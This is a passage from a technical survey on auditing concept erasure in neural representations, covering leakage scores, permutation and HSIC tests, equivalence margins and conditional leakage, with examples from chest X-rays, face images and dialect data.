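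Their probes were linear classifiers that predicted the grammatical features of words in context. For the indicator task, they built sets of four words, such as "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped". "Strolling" has a different grammatical form from the others, and "bumped" has an unrelated meaning. A similarity rule then picked the word that fitted least well with the rest. If erasure works, the rule should rarely pick the grammatical outlier and should usually pick the outlier in meaning. The English results were:

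| Representation | Probe F1 | Picked the grammatical outlier | Picked the outlier in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 9.4% | 77.5% |
| Regressive | 46.4% | 20.2% | 41.1% |
| Non-regressive | 64.2% | 3.6% | 88.7% |
| Random guessing | 37.5% | 25% | 25% |

The regressive version does better on the probes, but the non-regressive version does better on the indicator task. Levy and colleagues give more weight to the indicator task, partly because it also checks whether word meanings have survived.

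For a leakage audit, the probe result should count for more than the indicator's, because a linear probe still predicts the grammatical features well above chance after the non-regressive edit, and an attacker could do the same. The indicator's result shows only that these features no longer have much influence on which words are most similar. The rise from 9.4% to 20.2% does not show that the regressive version made grammar more prominent, because both of its outlier scores moved toward the 25% expected from random choices, as they would if the edit had only scrambled the similarities. A second version of the score, based on where the grammatical outlier ranks among the four words, barely changed in English and Hebrew and fell in Spanish.

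The gender experiment is stronger evidence for indicator tasks, because they revealed a pattern that the probe missed. But that probe was linear, so the experiment doesn't show that indicators can reveal information that a good nonlinear probe would miss. Indicators are most useful when people will use the vectors without further training, for example to search for similar words. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute scores are hard to interpret. They partly solve this in the grammar experiment by replacing each word with its dictionary form, which shows what complete erasure would look like. The similarity rule then picks the grammatical outlier in only 0.2% of the English sets.

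### Why error gaps between groups don't measure leakage

Fairness studies often report how much a task classifier's error rate differs between groups. That gap depends not only on the representation but also on the classifier's decisions and on how common each true answer is in each group.

An error gap can exist without any leak. Suppose every vector is identical, so X' contains no information, and the classifier always answers "yes". If "yes" is correct for 80% of one group and 20% of the other, the error rates are 20% and 80%. Conversely, adding a coordinate to X' that encodes each person's gender makes the leak complete, but the error gap stays the same if the task classifier gives that coordinate zero weight.

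The gap can also change while the representation stays the same. In the one-number example, a classifier that outputs "yes" for values above 1.36 does so for 9% of the narrow group and 25% of the wide group. If the correct output is "no" for everyone, these percentages are its error rates. Moving the threshold to zero makes it wrong for half of each group and closes the gap.

Erasure can therefore reduce leakage and widen an error gap. Pont and Garth tested several erasers on Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which 95% of the training birds appear on their usual background, land or water. The task is to identify the type of bird, and the concept to erase is the background. LEACE cut linear leakage from 80% to below 10%, but accuracy in the worst of the four groups (each bird type on each background) fell from 56.5% to 13.7%. When they used their own method to separate bird type from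 background before applying LEACE, leakage was again below 10%, but worst-group accuracy was 74.5%. We can therefore infer very little from low leakage about how the task classifier will treat each group.

The chest X-rays show the same thing. LEACE lowered the AUROC for detecting chest tubes from 0.934 to 0.804. Before erasure, a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.063 higher in patients with a tube than in those without one. After erasure, it was 0.194 lower, so the gap reversed and roughly tripled while leakage fell. A hospital that plans to use the classifier should report this gap, but as a measure of how well it diagnoses collapsed lungs in the two groups, not of how much tube information survives.

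### A compact report

For most privacy audits, AUROC is a good main score, with the cross-entropy reduction to show the size of the leak in bits. Accuracy is easy to understand and works well enough when the classes are nearly balanced. Each score needs its no-leak value, the score on raw representations, an interval around the score after erasure, and a positive control.

The table applies this format to the example with 10% positives, assuming the best possible probe and 10,000 test examples. The class means are 3 standard deviations apart before erasure and 1 apart after. The control is a planted signal with random labels, also 10% positive, whose class means are 0.25 standard deviations apart. The planted column gives a perfect probe's scores, and in a real audit the actual probe's scores would go next to them.

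| Score | No leak | Raw | Erased (95% interval) | Planted signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above baseline (points) | 0 | 6.6 | 0.13 (−0.04 to 0.30) | 0.00 |
| Balanced accuracy, best threshold | 50% | 93.3% | 69.1% (67.6% to 70.7%) | 55.0% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.983 | 0.760 (0.745 to 0.776) | 0.570 |
| Cross-entropy reduction (bits) | 0 | 0.340 | 0.062 (0.053 to 0.070) | 0.004 |

These intervals reflect only the choice of test examples and leave out the variation from retraining the probes, a limitation He and colleagues also note about their own intervals. Even so, the accuracy interval includes zero with 10,000 test examples, while the AUROC is about 27 standard errors above chance.

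## Testing whether nothing is left

A score that isn't significantly above chance, like the accuracy in that table, can mean that no concept information is left or that the test was too weak to detect what remains.

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that nothing is left, meaning that X' and C are independent. The auditor rejects this hypothesis if the observed data would be too surprising under it. The level of the test is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true, usually set at 5%, and the power is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. A low level protects against wrongly concluding that erasure failed, but the auditor needs high power to avoid wrongly concluding that it is complete.

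### Shuffling the labels

If the null hypothesis is true, the labels have nothing to do with the representations, and any other assignment of the same labels would have been equally likely. A permutation test compares the real assignment with random ones:

1. Split examples that the eraser has never seen into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a probe on the training set and score it on the test set.
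3. Shuffle the test labels, keep the probe's predictions as they are, and compute the score again. Repeat this B times.
4. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. The p-value is (1 + that count)/(B + 1).
5. Reject independence if the p-value is at most 0.05.

Suppose a probe gets 52.3% of 2,000 balanced test examples right, and 19 of 999 shuffles of the labels give at least that accuracy. The p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. We add 1 to both counts because the real labels are also one of the possible assignments, so an auditor who shuffles only 20 times can't get a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048.

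Ai and Niu (2026), in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*, state that a permutation test is valid for any score and any sample size, provided that the shuffles would leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged if the null hypothesis were true. A bad probe therefore lowers the test's power but doesn't inflate its false alarm rate.

For a balanced two-valued concept, a formula can replace the shuffling. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, point out that if no information is left, the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution, like heads in n coin flips. Accuracy then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 1.1 points for 2,000 examples, so an accuracy of 52.3% is about two standard deviations above chance.

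Shuffling is safer when the classes are unequal, because chance accuracy then depends on how often the probe guesses each class. On DIAL-Sentiment, always guessing the more common class is right 63.1% of the time. A probe that guesses that class for 80% of tweets, regardless of their content, is right about 58% of the time. If a probe with the same 80% rate scored 62.4% after erasure, as the nearest-neighbour classifier did, that would be clear evidence of a leak, even though the score is below the majority baseline. Shuffling accounts for this automatically, because the shuffled scores would centre on 58%.

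Unequal class sizes can also reduce the test's power. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) shows that a classifier that minimises overall error may never detect a difference, however large the sample, because the best guess for every example can still be the more common class. Minimising the average of the two classes' error rates fixes this.

The choice of score also affects the test's power. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) criticises accuracy tests for losing power by counting only right and wrong answers, and *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead. For two normal classes with slightly different means, accuracy needs about 57% more test examples than the best possible score, and AUROC only about 5% more. But the review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) suggests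 that power depends much more on the classifier than on the score. The results on DIAL-Mention support this, since detecting the neural network's 52.9% accuracy takes about six times as many test labels as detecting the nearest-neighbour classifier's 57.3%.

If the probe is scored on its training examples or by cross-validation, the auditor has to shuffle all the labels, not just the test labels, and retrain the probe for each shuffle. This is because a flexible probe fits random labels too.

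### A test that needs no probe

A kernel test skips the probe and compares similarities directly. Let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of the erased representations of examples i and j, measured for instance by a Gaussian kernel. Let Lᵢⱼ be 1 if the two examples have the same concept label and 0 otherwise. Centre both tables by subtracting each row's average and each column's average and adding back the overall average. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, is the average product of their entries:

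HSIC = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ

It is large when examples with the same label tend to be similar. For a balanced two-valued concept, it simplifies to (A₀₀ + A₁₁ − 2A₀₁)/8, where A₀₀ and A₁₁ are the average similarities within each class and A₀₁ is the average similarity across classes.

In the one-number example, where X' has a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 2 in the other, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives average similarities of 0.577 and 0.333 within the classes and 0.408 across them. The population HSIC is therefore 0.012. With a linear kernel, which multiplies the two numbers, all three averages are zero, so HSIC is zero too. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) explains that a linear kernel can detect only linear relationships. LEACE removes these by design, so it would pass the test with a linear kernel.

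If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. A kernel is characteristic if two distributions with the same average kernel features must be identical (*Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data*, 2026). Gaussian kernels are characteristic, and so is the same-label kernel, because its average features are the label frequencies. Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, shows that when both kernels are characteristic, the test's power approaches 100% as the sample grows, whatever form the dependence takes.

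*Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels* (2017) shows that this doesn't always extend to the joint independence of three or more variables. An auditor testing two erased concepts together can avoid the problem by giving each combination of their values its own label.

These guarantees concern the population value. On a finite sample, HSIC comes out above zero even when X' and C are independent. In the one-number example, shuffling the labels of 1,000 examples gives values averaging about 0.0003. The exact distribution of these values depends on the data in a complicated way, so auditors usually find it by shuffling, as Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey (2025) explain in *Cheap Permutation Testing*. For 5,000 examples, each shuffle requires going through 25 million pairs again. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues propose dividing the examples into bins and shuffling whole bins, which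 takes far less computation. They prove that the test loses little power with a fixed number of bins, even as the sample grows.

HSIC uses every label for testing, whereas a probe needs some for training, but a kernel can't adapt to the data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared the two approaches on pairs of research areas, using word data from conference papers. A small neural network detected the difference in every trial, and a kernel test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials. These results don't settle which test is better for an audit, because Lopez-Paz and Oquab were promoting classifier tests and research areas are much easier to tell apart than well-erased classes.

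### The same representation passes and fails

Simai and colleagues applied an HSIC permutation test to their eraser. They drew 20 separate subsamples of held-out tweets at each of three sizes, shuffled the labels 500 times for each subsample, and tested at the 5% level. The table gives the number of subsamples in which the test rejected independence.

| Dataset | Representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
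|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention | Original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DIAL-Mention | Erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DIAL-Sentiment | Original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DIAL-Sentiment | Erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If erasure were complete, the test would reject about one subsample in 20 by chance at every size. Four or more rejections would happen only 1.6% of the time, and ten or more about once in 100 million. Some information about race clearly survived on both datasets.

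Yet an auditor with any one of the samples of 1,000 tweets would have found no evidence of it, while one with 5,000 tweets from DIAL-Mention would probably have declared the erasure a failure. The representation is the same in both cases, so whether a test rejects independence depends as much on the sample as on the eraser.

The test was also less sensitive than it could have been. The eraser's training penalised an approximate version of HSIC with the same kinds of kernel, so the test measured the form of dependence the eraser was best at removing. On DIAL-Mention, a trained nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3% accuracy would have an 80% chance of detecting the leak with only about 290 test labels. This assumes that both results describe the same version of the erased representation, and the 290 excludes the labels used as the classifier's neighbours.

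Simai and colleagues fairly say that the remaining dependence takes thousands of samples to detect. They also report that erasure reduced HSIC, which measures this dependence, at least 84-fold on DIAL-Mention and 67-fold on DIAL-Sentiment. These figures are more useful than the rejection counts because they don't depend on sample size in the same way.

### How many labels a test needs

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the power of an accuracy test. If the trained probe is right 50% + ε of the time, and there are n balanced test examples, the power is about

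Φ((ε√n − z/2)/√(1/4 − ε²))

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. For 80% power, a probe with 52% accuracy needs about 3,900 test labels, and one with 51% accuracy needs about 15,500. Halving the advantage over chance quadruples the number of labels.

The formula counts only test labels, but the probe also needs training labels. In the earlier example, the leak is spread over 768 dimensions, and a reader who knows the right direction is correct 59.9% of the time. If the auditor has 2,000 labels, training on 1,600 and testing on 400 gives the probe about 53.4% accuracy, but the test has only 38% power. Training on 1,000 and testing on 1,000 lowers accuracy to 52.7% but raises power to 53%. The usual 80–20 split, though sensible for building a classifier, can therefore be a poor choice when testing for a small leak.

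### Requiring evidence that the leak is small

An erasure is more likely to pass a significance test when the auditor has less data. With only 100 test labels, an auditor has about a three in four chance of missing a leak that gives the probe 55% accuracy. With millions of labels, the auditor would reject almost any erasure, since an eraser fitted to a finite sample nearly always leaves some difference between the classes.

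In an equivalence test, the auditor fixes a margin in advance, assumes that the leak is at least that large, and accepts the erasure only if the data strongly contradict this assumption. In practice, the upper end of a confidence interval for the leak must lie below the margin. With a one-sided 95% bound, a probe whose leak equals or exceeds the margin passes at most about 5% of the time.

The table gives the number of test labels for a balanced concept. In the last column, the probe scores exactly 50%.

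| Accuracy | Labels for an 80% chance of detecting it | Labels needed to rule it out after a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 270 |
| 53% | 1,700 | 750 |
| 52% | 3,900 | 1,700 |
| 51% | 15,500 | 6,800 |

A margin of one point therefore needs about 6,800 labels. With that many, an erasure that leaves nothing for this probe would still fail about half of audits, because a probe with a true accuracy of 50% scores above 50% about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the auditor needs about 15,500 labels, practically the same number as for detecting a one-point leak.

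Few published audits come close to this. Avitan and colleagues used 2,400 test texts and 300 test images. On a balanced concept, a score of exactly 50% would rule out only leaks above about 1.7 points for the texts and 4.7 points for the images. Their threshold for "at chance" was half a point, and establishing a margin that narrow would take about 27,000 labels.

The margin should depend on how much harm a leak could do. Even a one-point margin allows X' to fully expose 2% of people, which is 2,000 people in a release covering 100,000. An auditor who worries about such cases needs a separate limit on how many people a probe can identify with high confidence.

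Since an attacker can reverse a probe's answers, the auditor should also set a lower limit and require the whole interval to lie between the two limits.

### Margins taken from noise

To set their margins, He and colleagues shuffled the concept labels in the attacker's training data among people with the same task label, then retrained the attacker and measured its AUROC on people with the same task label. The margin is either 0.02 or the 97.5th percentile of these AUROCs minus 0.5, whichever is larger. It was 0.0233 for CelebA and 0.0785 for the chest X-rays.

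This margin describes how well an attacker trained on meaningless labels can appear to do, and it works well as a threshold for claiming a leak. After LEACE, the AUROC for chest tubes had a 95% interval of 0.744 to 0.797, far above 0.5785, so this kind of noise can't explain the result.

A leak below the margin may still be unacceptable. An AUROC of 0.5785 is possible even if an attacker can identify with certainty 16% of the patients who have tubes and knows nothing about the others. The X-ray margin is more than three times as wide as the CelebA one mainly because the data are less informative, with only 34 images per test fold showing a tube without a collapsed lung. If auditors used such margins as tolerances, the least informative studies would have the loosest standard.

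The X-ray margin is uncertain because He and colleagues calculated it from 20 shuffles, so the 97.5th percentile depends almost entirely on the two highest scores.

They also used the margin to compare LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises class means separately within each task label. They required TC-LEACE's leakage to exceed LEACE's by less than the margin, which they describe as a detection margin rather than a tolerance for more leakage. For their main X-ray model, the difference in AUROC was −0.004 (interval −0.021 to 0.014), which would pass even with a margin of 0.02. For the two secondary models, leakage was higher with TC-LEACE, by 0.025 (0.003 to 0.046) and 0.023 (0.007 to 0.038). Both increases are statistically detectable, and they pass with a margin of 0.0785 but would fail with one of 0.02.

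### Many probes and many concepts

An auditor who tests four probes on each of three concepts runs twelve tests. If nothing is left and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 46%.

Holm's method corrects for this. The auditor compares the smallest of the twelve p-values with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below. The correction changed one conclusion when He et al. applied it to twelve tests on CelebA. They had predicted that TC-LEACE would do less damage to a linear task classifier than LEACE. The p-values for the four image models ranged from 0.014 to 0.039 before correction and from 0.056 to 0.109 afterwards, so they reported that the prediction had failed.

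Shuffling can also correct for testing several probes on the same test set. For each shuffle, the auditor scores every probe and records the highest score, then compares the highest score on the unshuffled data with these recorded scores. Adding probes that make similar predictions then reduces power only slightly, whereas Holm's method treats each one as a separate chance of a false alarm. The same approach works for restarts and settings if the auditor includes every version tried on the test set.

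Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple probes if the auditor claims that all four are below the margin. Every probe has to pass, so adding more can't make a false pass more likely, and each can use an ordinary 95% bound. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. He and colleagues used one for a claim with two parts, taking the larger p-value as the p-value for the whole claim. Requiring every probe to pass lowers the test's power. If each of four probes has an 80% chance of passing and their results are independent, the chance that all four pass is 41%.

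### Several images of the same person

Shuffling individual images can produce false alarms when several come from the same person. Suppose a test set has 2,000 face images, 20 for each of 100 people, and the concept never varies within a person. A probe that has learned nothing about the concept but gives the same answer for all of a person's images makes only 100 independent guesses, so its accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points. Shuffling the images individually would give an estimate of 1.1 points, and the test would reject independence about 38% of the time instead of 5%.

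The auditor should therefore move labels between people, keeping each person's labels together. This is straightforward when everyone has the same number of images. Otherwise, the auditor can assign one label per person, or swap labels only between people with equal numbers of images. Confidence intervals should also account for this grouping; for example, He and colleagues calculate theirs by resampling whole patients or identities.

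When the concept varies within a person, as when a patient has a chest tube in one X-ray but not another, the auditor can also shuffle labels within each patient. This tests whether X' contains information about which of a patient's images show a tube. It can't detect information about which patients ever had tubes, and patients whose images all have the same label contribute nothing to the test. In the stress dataset that Lin and colleagues examined, 14 of the 17 people had only one label, so a within-person test would use only the other three.

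Within-patient shuffling also assumes that the order of the images doesn't matter. If tubes usually appear in early X-rays and a patient's lungs look healthier in later ones, the labels aren't interchangeable even within a patient.

### When the eraser has seen the test labels

A permutation test doesn't work if the custodian fitted the eraser to the test examples. LEACE makes the class means equal for the real labels but not for shuffled ones, so the two are no longer interchangeable. With a linear kernel, HSIC is exactly zero for the real labels and positive for practically every shuffle, so the p-value is 1 however badly the eraser works on new people.

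More sensitive kernels are also affected, though less, because equal means make the classes more similar under a Gaussian kernel too. A high p-value from such a test shouldn't be taken as evidence that the concept information is gone.

Repeating the erasure for every shuffle doesn't solve the problem. In this procedure, the auditor shuffles the labels of the original representations, fits a new eraser to each shuffled version, and recalculates the score. This validly tests whether the *original* representation is independent of the concept, but everyone already assumes it isn't. A rejection therefore doesn't establish that anything survived erasure.

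### Testing as labels arrive

Labels are expensive, so an auditor might test after each new batch and stop at the first significant result. This raises the false-alarm rate, because each test is another chance to get a significant result by luck. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, testing after each of five equal batches raises the rate to about 14%.

For a balanced two-valued concept, the online codelength provides a valid alternative, because the chance of ever saving k bits by luck, at any point in the sequence, is at most 2⁻ᵏ. The auditor can therefore check the total saving after every label and reject independence as soon as it reaches 4.3 bits, which would happen by luck with probability at most about 0.05. A well-calibrated probe with 52% accuracy saves about 0.00115 bits per label, so it reaches that total after about 3,700 labels on average, but an overconfident probe may never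 reach it.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues mention a different kind of sequential test, in which the auditor already has all the labels and stops shuffling once the outcome is clear. If half of the first 100 shuffles beat the real score, the auditor has little reason to run another 900. Stopping early saves computation but not labels, and the auditor still needs a stopping rule that keeps the p-value valid.

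### Which readers a passing result covers

An equivalence test bounds the accuracy of the probes the auditor trained. More test labels narrow the interval around a probe's score, but they don't make the probe better at finding the concept. On DIAL-Mention, with a margin of five points and 10,000 test labels, the neural network's 52.9% would pass, while the support vector machine's 56.0% and the nearest-neighbour classifier's 57.3% would fail.

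A report of a passing result should state which probes were used and how many labels they were trained on, as in "After training on 50,000 labels, none of these four probes exceeded 51% accuracy on new people, with 95% confidence." An attacker with a different kind of probe, or ten times as many labels, might still do better. No test can rule this out without further assumptions, because a sample can't provide a useful upper bound on the accuracy of every possible probe.

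One kernel test can cover a whole family of readers. HSIC for a two-valued concept is proportional to the square of the maximum mean discrepancy, which *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* describes as the largest difference between the class means of any function in a certain set. For a Gaussian kernel, the set contains smooth functions whose values can't change too quickly. An upper confidence bound on HSIC therefore limits the difference between class means for every function in the set, including functions nobody has trained. If the kernel widths before and after erasure are comparable, the 84-fold reduction in HSIC on DIAL-Mention means that the largest difference between class means fell about ninefold.

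That bound doesn't carry over to classifiers with sharp boundaries. A neural network or a nearest-neighbour rule can change its output over a very short distance, and a smooth function must be scaled up enormously to approximate that change. The bound on what the smooth function can reveal grows by the same factor and soon becomes too loose to rule anything out.

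## Features correlated with the concept

A probe can predict the concept well on new people without detecting it directly. In CANDID-PTX, for example, a probe can predict chest tubes by recognising collapsed lungs. X' and C are then dependent even if X' contains no trace of the tubes, and a test with a large enough sample will detect that dependence. The auditor can't tell from this result whether the eraser left behind anything it should have removed.

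He and colleagues therefore separate two ways of learning about C from X'. They call it imputation when X' reveals the task label W, which makes C easier to guess. Conditional leakage occurs when X' reveals something about C among examples with the same task label. A hospital that releases representations for detecting collapsed lungs can't avoid imputation, because the representations are supposed to reveal collapsed lungs, but it may still hope to prevent conditional leakage.

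### What the task label gives away

The imputation ceiling is the best AUROC for C that anyone can reach from the task label alone. When W and C each take two values, it depends only on how much more common W = 1 is in one concept class than in the other:

b = P(W = 1 | C = 1) − P(W = 1 | C = 0)

imputation ceiling = 1/2 + |b|/2

In CANDID-PTX, 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without a tube. That makes b about 0.77 and the ceiling 0.886.

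The formula comes from comparing random pairs of images, one with a tube and one without. In 78.45% of pairs, only the image with the tube shows a collapsed lung, so ranking by diagnosis puts the pair in the right order. In 20.25%, both images have the same diagnosis, and the tie counts as half right. In the remaining 1.30%, the order is wrong. The AUROC is therefore 78.45% plus half of 20.25%.

If X' contains no information about C beyond what W provides, no score computed from X' can exceed the ceiling, even if the attacker also knows W. Among images with the same diagnosis, the score has the same distribution with and without a tube, so it orders those pairs no better than chance. For pairs with different diagnoses, it can do no better than order them by diagnosis.

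An AUROC clearly above the ceiling is therefore evidence of conditional leakage, but a lower one doesn't rule it out, because a score may rank pairs with different diagnoses poorly and pairs with the same diagnosis well.

### Measuring leakage within a task label

Conditional AUROC removes the contribution of imputation. The auditor computes the AUROC for C separately for examples with W = 0 and W = 1, then averages the two, weighting each by its number of positive–negative pairs. All examples in a group have the same task label W, so knowing W doesn't help rank them, and chance performance is 0.5.

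The overall score can be at chance when the conditional score is perfect. In the first section's example of two fair coins, where X' is W xor C, the ceiling and the best overall AUROC are both 0.5. But X' equals C when W = 0 and is the opposite of C when W = 1, so an attacker who knows W has a conditional AUROC of 1.

A conditional audit will miss even this leak if it applies the same scoring rule to both groups. A score that always treats X' = 1 as a sign of C = 1 has an AUROC of 1 in one group and 0 in the other, which average to 0.5. Adding the task label W as an input to a linear probe doesn't help, because the probe still gives X' the same weight in both groups. The auditor needs either a separate probe for each task label or a nonlinear probe that receives W, and should report each group's AUROC as well as the average.

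Conditional V-information, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2021, expresses the same idea in bits. They wanted to measure what a language model's representation adds to a simpler baseline, such as the identity of a word. With the task label as the baseline, the definition is

I_V(X'→C | W) = H_V(C | W) − H_V(C | W, X')

The auditor trains two probes to predict the concept, one from W alone and one from both W and X'. Subtracting the second probe's cross-entropy on new examples from the first's estimates how much information X' adds about the concept beyond W. If W is a task label with a few values, the concept's frequency among examples with each value can replace the first probe.

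Knowing the diagnosis reduces the chest tubes' entropy from 0.38 to 0.23 bits, so X' can add at most 0.23 bits. The estimate still depends on the probe family. In the coin-flip example, it is 0 bits with logistic regression on W and X', but 1 bit with a separate logistic regression for each value of W.

### The chest X-ray study

He and colleagues applied these measures to the chest X-rays, with the diagnosis as the task label and the tube as the concept. In their scenario, the attacker might be a hospital that receives the release, knows which of its own patients had tubes, and tries to infer which patients at other hospitals had them.

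They compared LEACE with TC-LEACE, their variant that equalises class means within each diagnosis. They trained an overall attacker on X' alone and a conditional attacker that also received the diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs for their main image model, RAD-DINO.

| What the model detects | Raw | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis (conditional) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
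| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Among patients with the same diagnosis, the conditional attacker still detected tubes in the LEACE release with an AUROC of 0.771, yet the release would have passed two common audits. In the first, the hospital trains a linear probe on the data it used to fit the eraser and checks that the probe is at chance. The probe scored exactly 0.5, as it must after LEACE. In the second, the hospital compares the overall attack with the ceiling set by the diagnosis alone. The attack scored 0.804, well below the ceiling of 0.886, so X' seemed to reveal no more than the diagnosis does.

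The second audit missed this because only 20% of the pairs behind the overall AUROC have the same diagnosis. A score that correctly orders 77% of the same-diagnosis pairs and 81% of the pairs with different diagnoses has an overall AUROC of 0.804. The diagnosis itself correctly orders over 98% of the pairs with different diagnoses. Erasure had made the diagnosis harder for the attacker to read, which hid how much X' still revealed about the tubes.

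The problem shows up even in an overall score if the attacker is given the diagnosis. The attacker could rank every patient with a collapsed lung above every patient without one, then use the conditional attack to order patients within each group. With a conditional AUROC of 0.771, this would give an overall AUROC of about 0.94, clearly above the ceiling.

The hospital would also choose the wrong eraser if it relied on the overall score. The two erasers leave almost the same conditional leakage, but TC-LEACE looks leakier overall, at 0.857 against 0.804 for LEACE, because it leaves the diagnosis easy to read and the diagnosis predicts tubes. With LEACE, the hospital would give up much of a linear classifier's ability to detect collapsed lungs and gain almost no protection beyond making the diagnosis harder to read.

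Even that protection applies mainly to linear classifiers. After LEACE, a linear classifier's score for collapsed lungs detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.569, barely better than chance. The score from a neural network trained on the same task detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.880, almost at the ceiling.

The evidence comes from one pair of attributes at one hospital, and He and colleagues had explored these data before they fixed their analysis plan. The group without a collapsed lung contributes about half of the conditional AUROC's weight, even though each test fold has only 34 images from that group with a tube. Still, the same pattern appeared in two other image models, and the leak is much too large to be sampling noise.

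The problem is also much smaller when the task and concept are only weakly related. Across the 85 CelebA attribute pairs, the overall AUROC after LEACE exceeded the conditional AUROC by 0.003 on average, and by 0.008 to 0.010 in the third of pairs with the strongest association. For most of the 85 pairs, an overall audit with a neural network would have given nearly the same answer as a conditional one.

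### Why the means can't be equal both overall and within groups

He et al. prove that no eraser can equalise the means in both senses when W and C are associated and a linear classifier can still predict W from X'.

Suppose the two concept classes have equal means within each task label. Write m₀ for the mean of X' among all examples with W = 0, and m₁ for the mean among those with W = 1. The mean of a concept class depends only on how many of its members have each task label:

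mean of X' given C = c: m₀ + P(W = 1 | C = c)(m₁ − m₀)

Subtracting the mean for C = 0 from the mean for C = 1 gives b(m₁ − m₀). This difference must be zero for the overall means to be equal as well. Since b isn't zero, m₁ must equal m₀, and then no linear predictor of W can have a lower expected loss than a constant.

The same argument covers complete independence, because the average of any bounded function of X' must also be equal for W = 0 and W = 1. If X' is independent of C both overall and within each task label, it therefore contains no information about a W that is associated with C. The usual perfect nonlinear eraser makes X' independent of C overall, so it must leave conditional leakage if X' is still useful for the task.

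The conflict shows up in a linear score for collapsed lungs. Suppose that after LEACE, a collapsed lung raises the average score by 1 unit, whether or not the patient has a tube. For patients with and without tubes to have the same overall mean, those with tubes must score 0.77 units lower on average than those without tubes who have the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then treat a low score for that diagnosis as a sign of a tube.

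This shift also makes the classifier worse at detecting collapsed lungs. An image of a collapsed lung with a tube now scores on average only 0.23 units above an image with neither, and such comparisons make up 39% of the pairs that determine the classifier's AUROC. Comparisons between a collapsed lung without a tube and a tube without a collapsed lung become easier, but they make up only 0.6% of the pairs. In the real data, 73% of the linear classifier's loss came from pairs in which only one image had a tube.

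Sampling error in the eraser can't explain all of the linear conditional leakage, because some remained when He and colleagues fitted the erasers to the released images. After LEACE, a logistic regression given the diagnosis detected tubes with AUROCs of 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, its AUROCs were 0.502 and 0.483, but a neural network still reached a conditional AUROC of 0.655.

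The same conflict applies to SPLINCE, an eraser that equalises the overall means while preserving the covariance between X' and the task label. Because it keeps the linear task signal, it must leave a mean difference within at least one task label.

### How removing a difference can add information

Given only a tube label, post-hoc orthogonalization (the regression method mentioned earlier) subtracts the overall mean difference between patients with and without a tube from the representation of every patient who has one. Part of that difference comes from the diagnosis, so the subtraction can create a new difference between tube and non-tube patients who have the same diagnosis.

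Suppose one coordinate of X is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. It reveals nothing about tubes beyond the diagnosis. Its mean is 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among the others, so orthogonalization subtracts 0.77 from every patient with a tube:

| Patient | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung, no tube | 0 | 0 |
| No collapsed lung, tube | 0 | −0.77 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 1 | 1 |
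| Collapsed lung, tube | 1 | 0.23 |

The overall means are now equal, but the conditional leakage has gone from none to complete. Each kind of patient has a different value, so a nonlinear reader can identify every tube.

In He and colleagues' experiments, orthogonalization also raised a neural network's conditional AUROC for tubes on real representations, from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 for DINOv2 and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP. A hospital that used orthogonalization to protect patients' treatment history would have made that history easier to infer.

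### Linear leakage within classes on other datasets

Pont and Garth found conditional leakage even with linear probes. They applied erasers to four datasets and kept only settings that met their 10% limit on overall linear leakage. They then trained a separate linear probe within each task class. The table shows the leakage they measured with those probes.

| Dataset | Task and concept | Raw | LEACE | KRaM |
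|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type, background | 85.7% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Surgeons and nurses from Bias in Bios | Profession, gender | 98.6% | 95.1% | 58.7% |
| DIAL-Mention | Mention of a user, dialect | 61.8% | 38.1% | 23.6% |
| Jigsaw (online comments) | Toxicity, mention of gender or sexuality | 51.9% | 33.4% | 22.9% |

Among surgeons and nurses, a leakage of 95.1% means a balanced accuracy of about 97.5%. Someone who knows a person's profession could predict their gender from the LEACE representation almost as accurately as from the original one.

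The overall mean difference between men and women combines the gender differences within each profession with the difference between surgeons and nurses. LEACE removes one direction, which is determined by this combined difference. A linear classifier can still detect the gender differences within the professions unless they point the same way in both.

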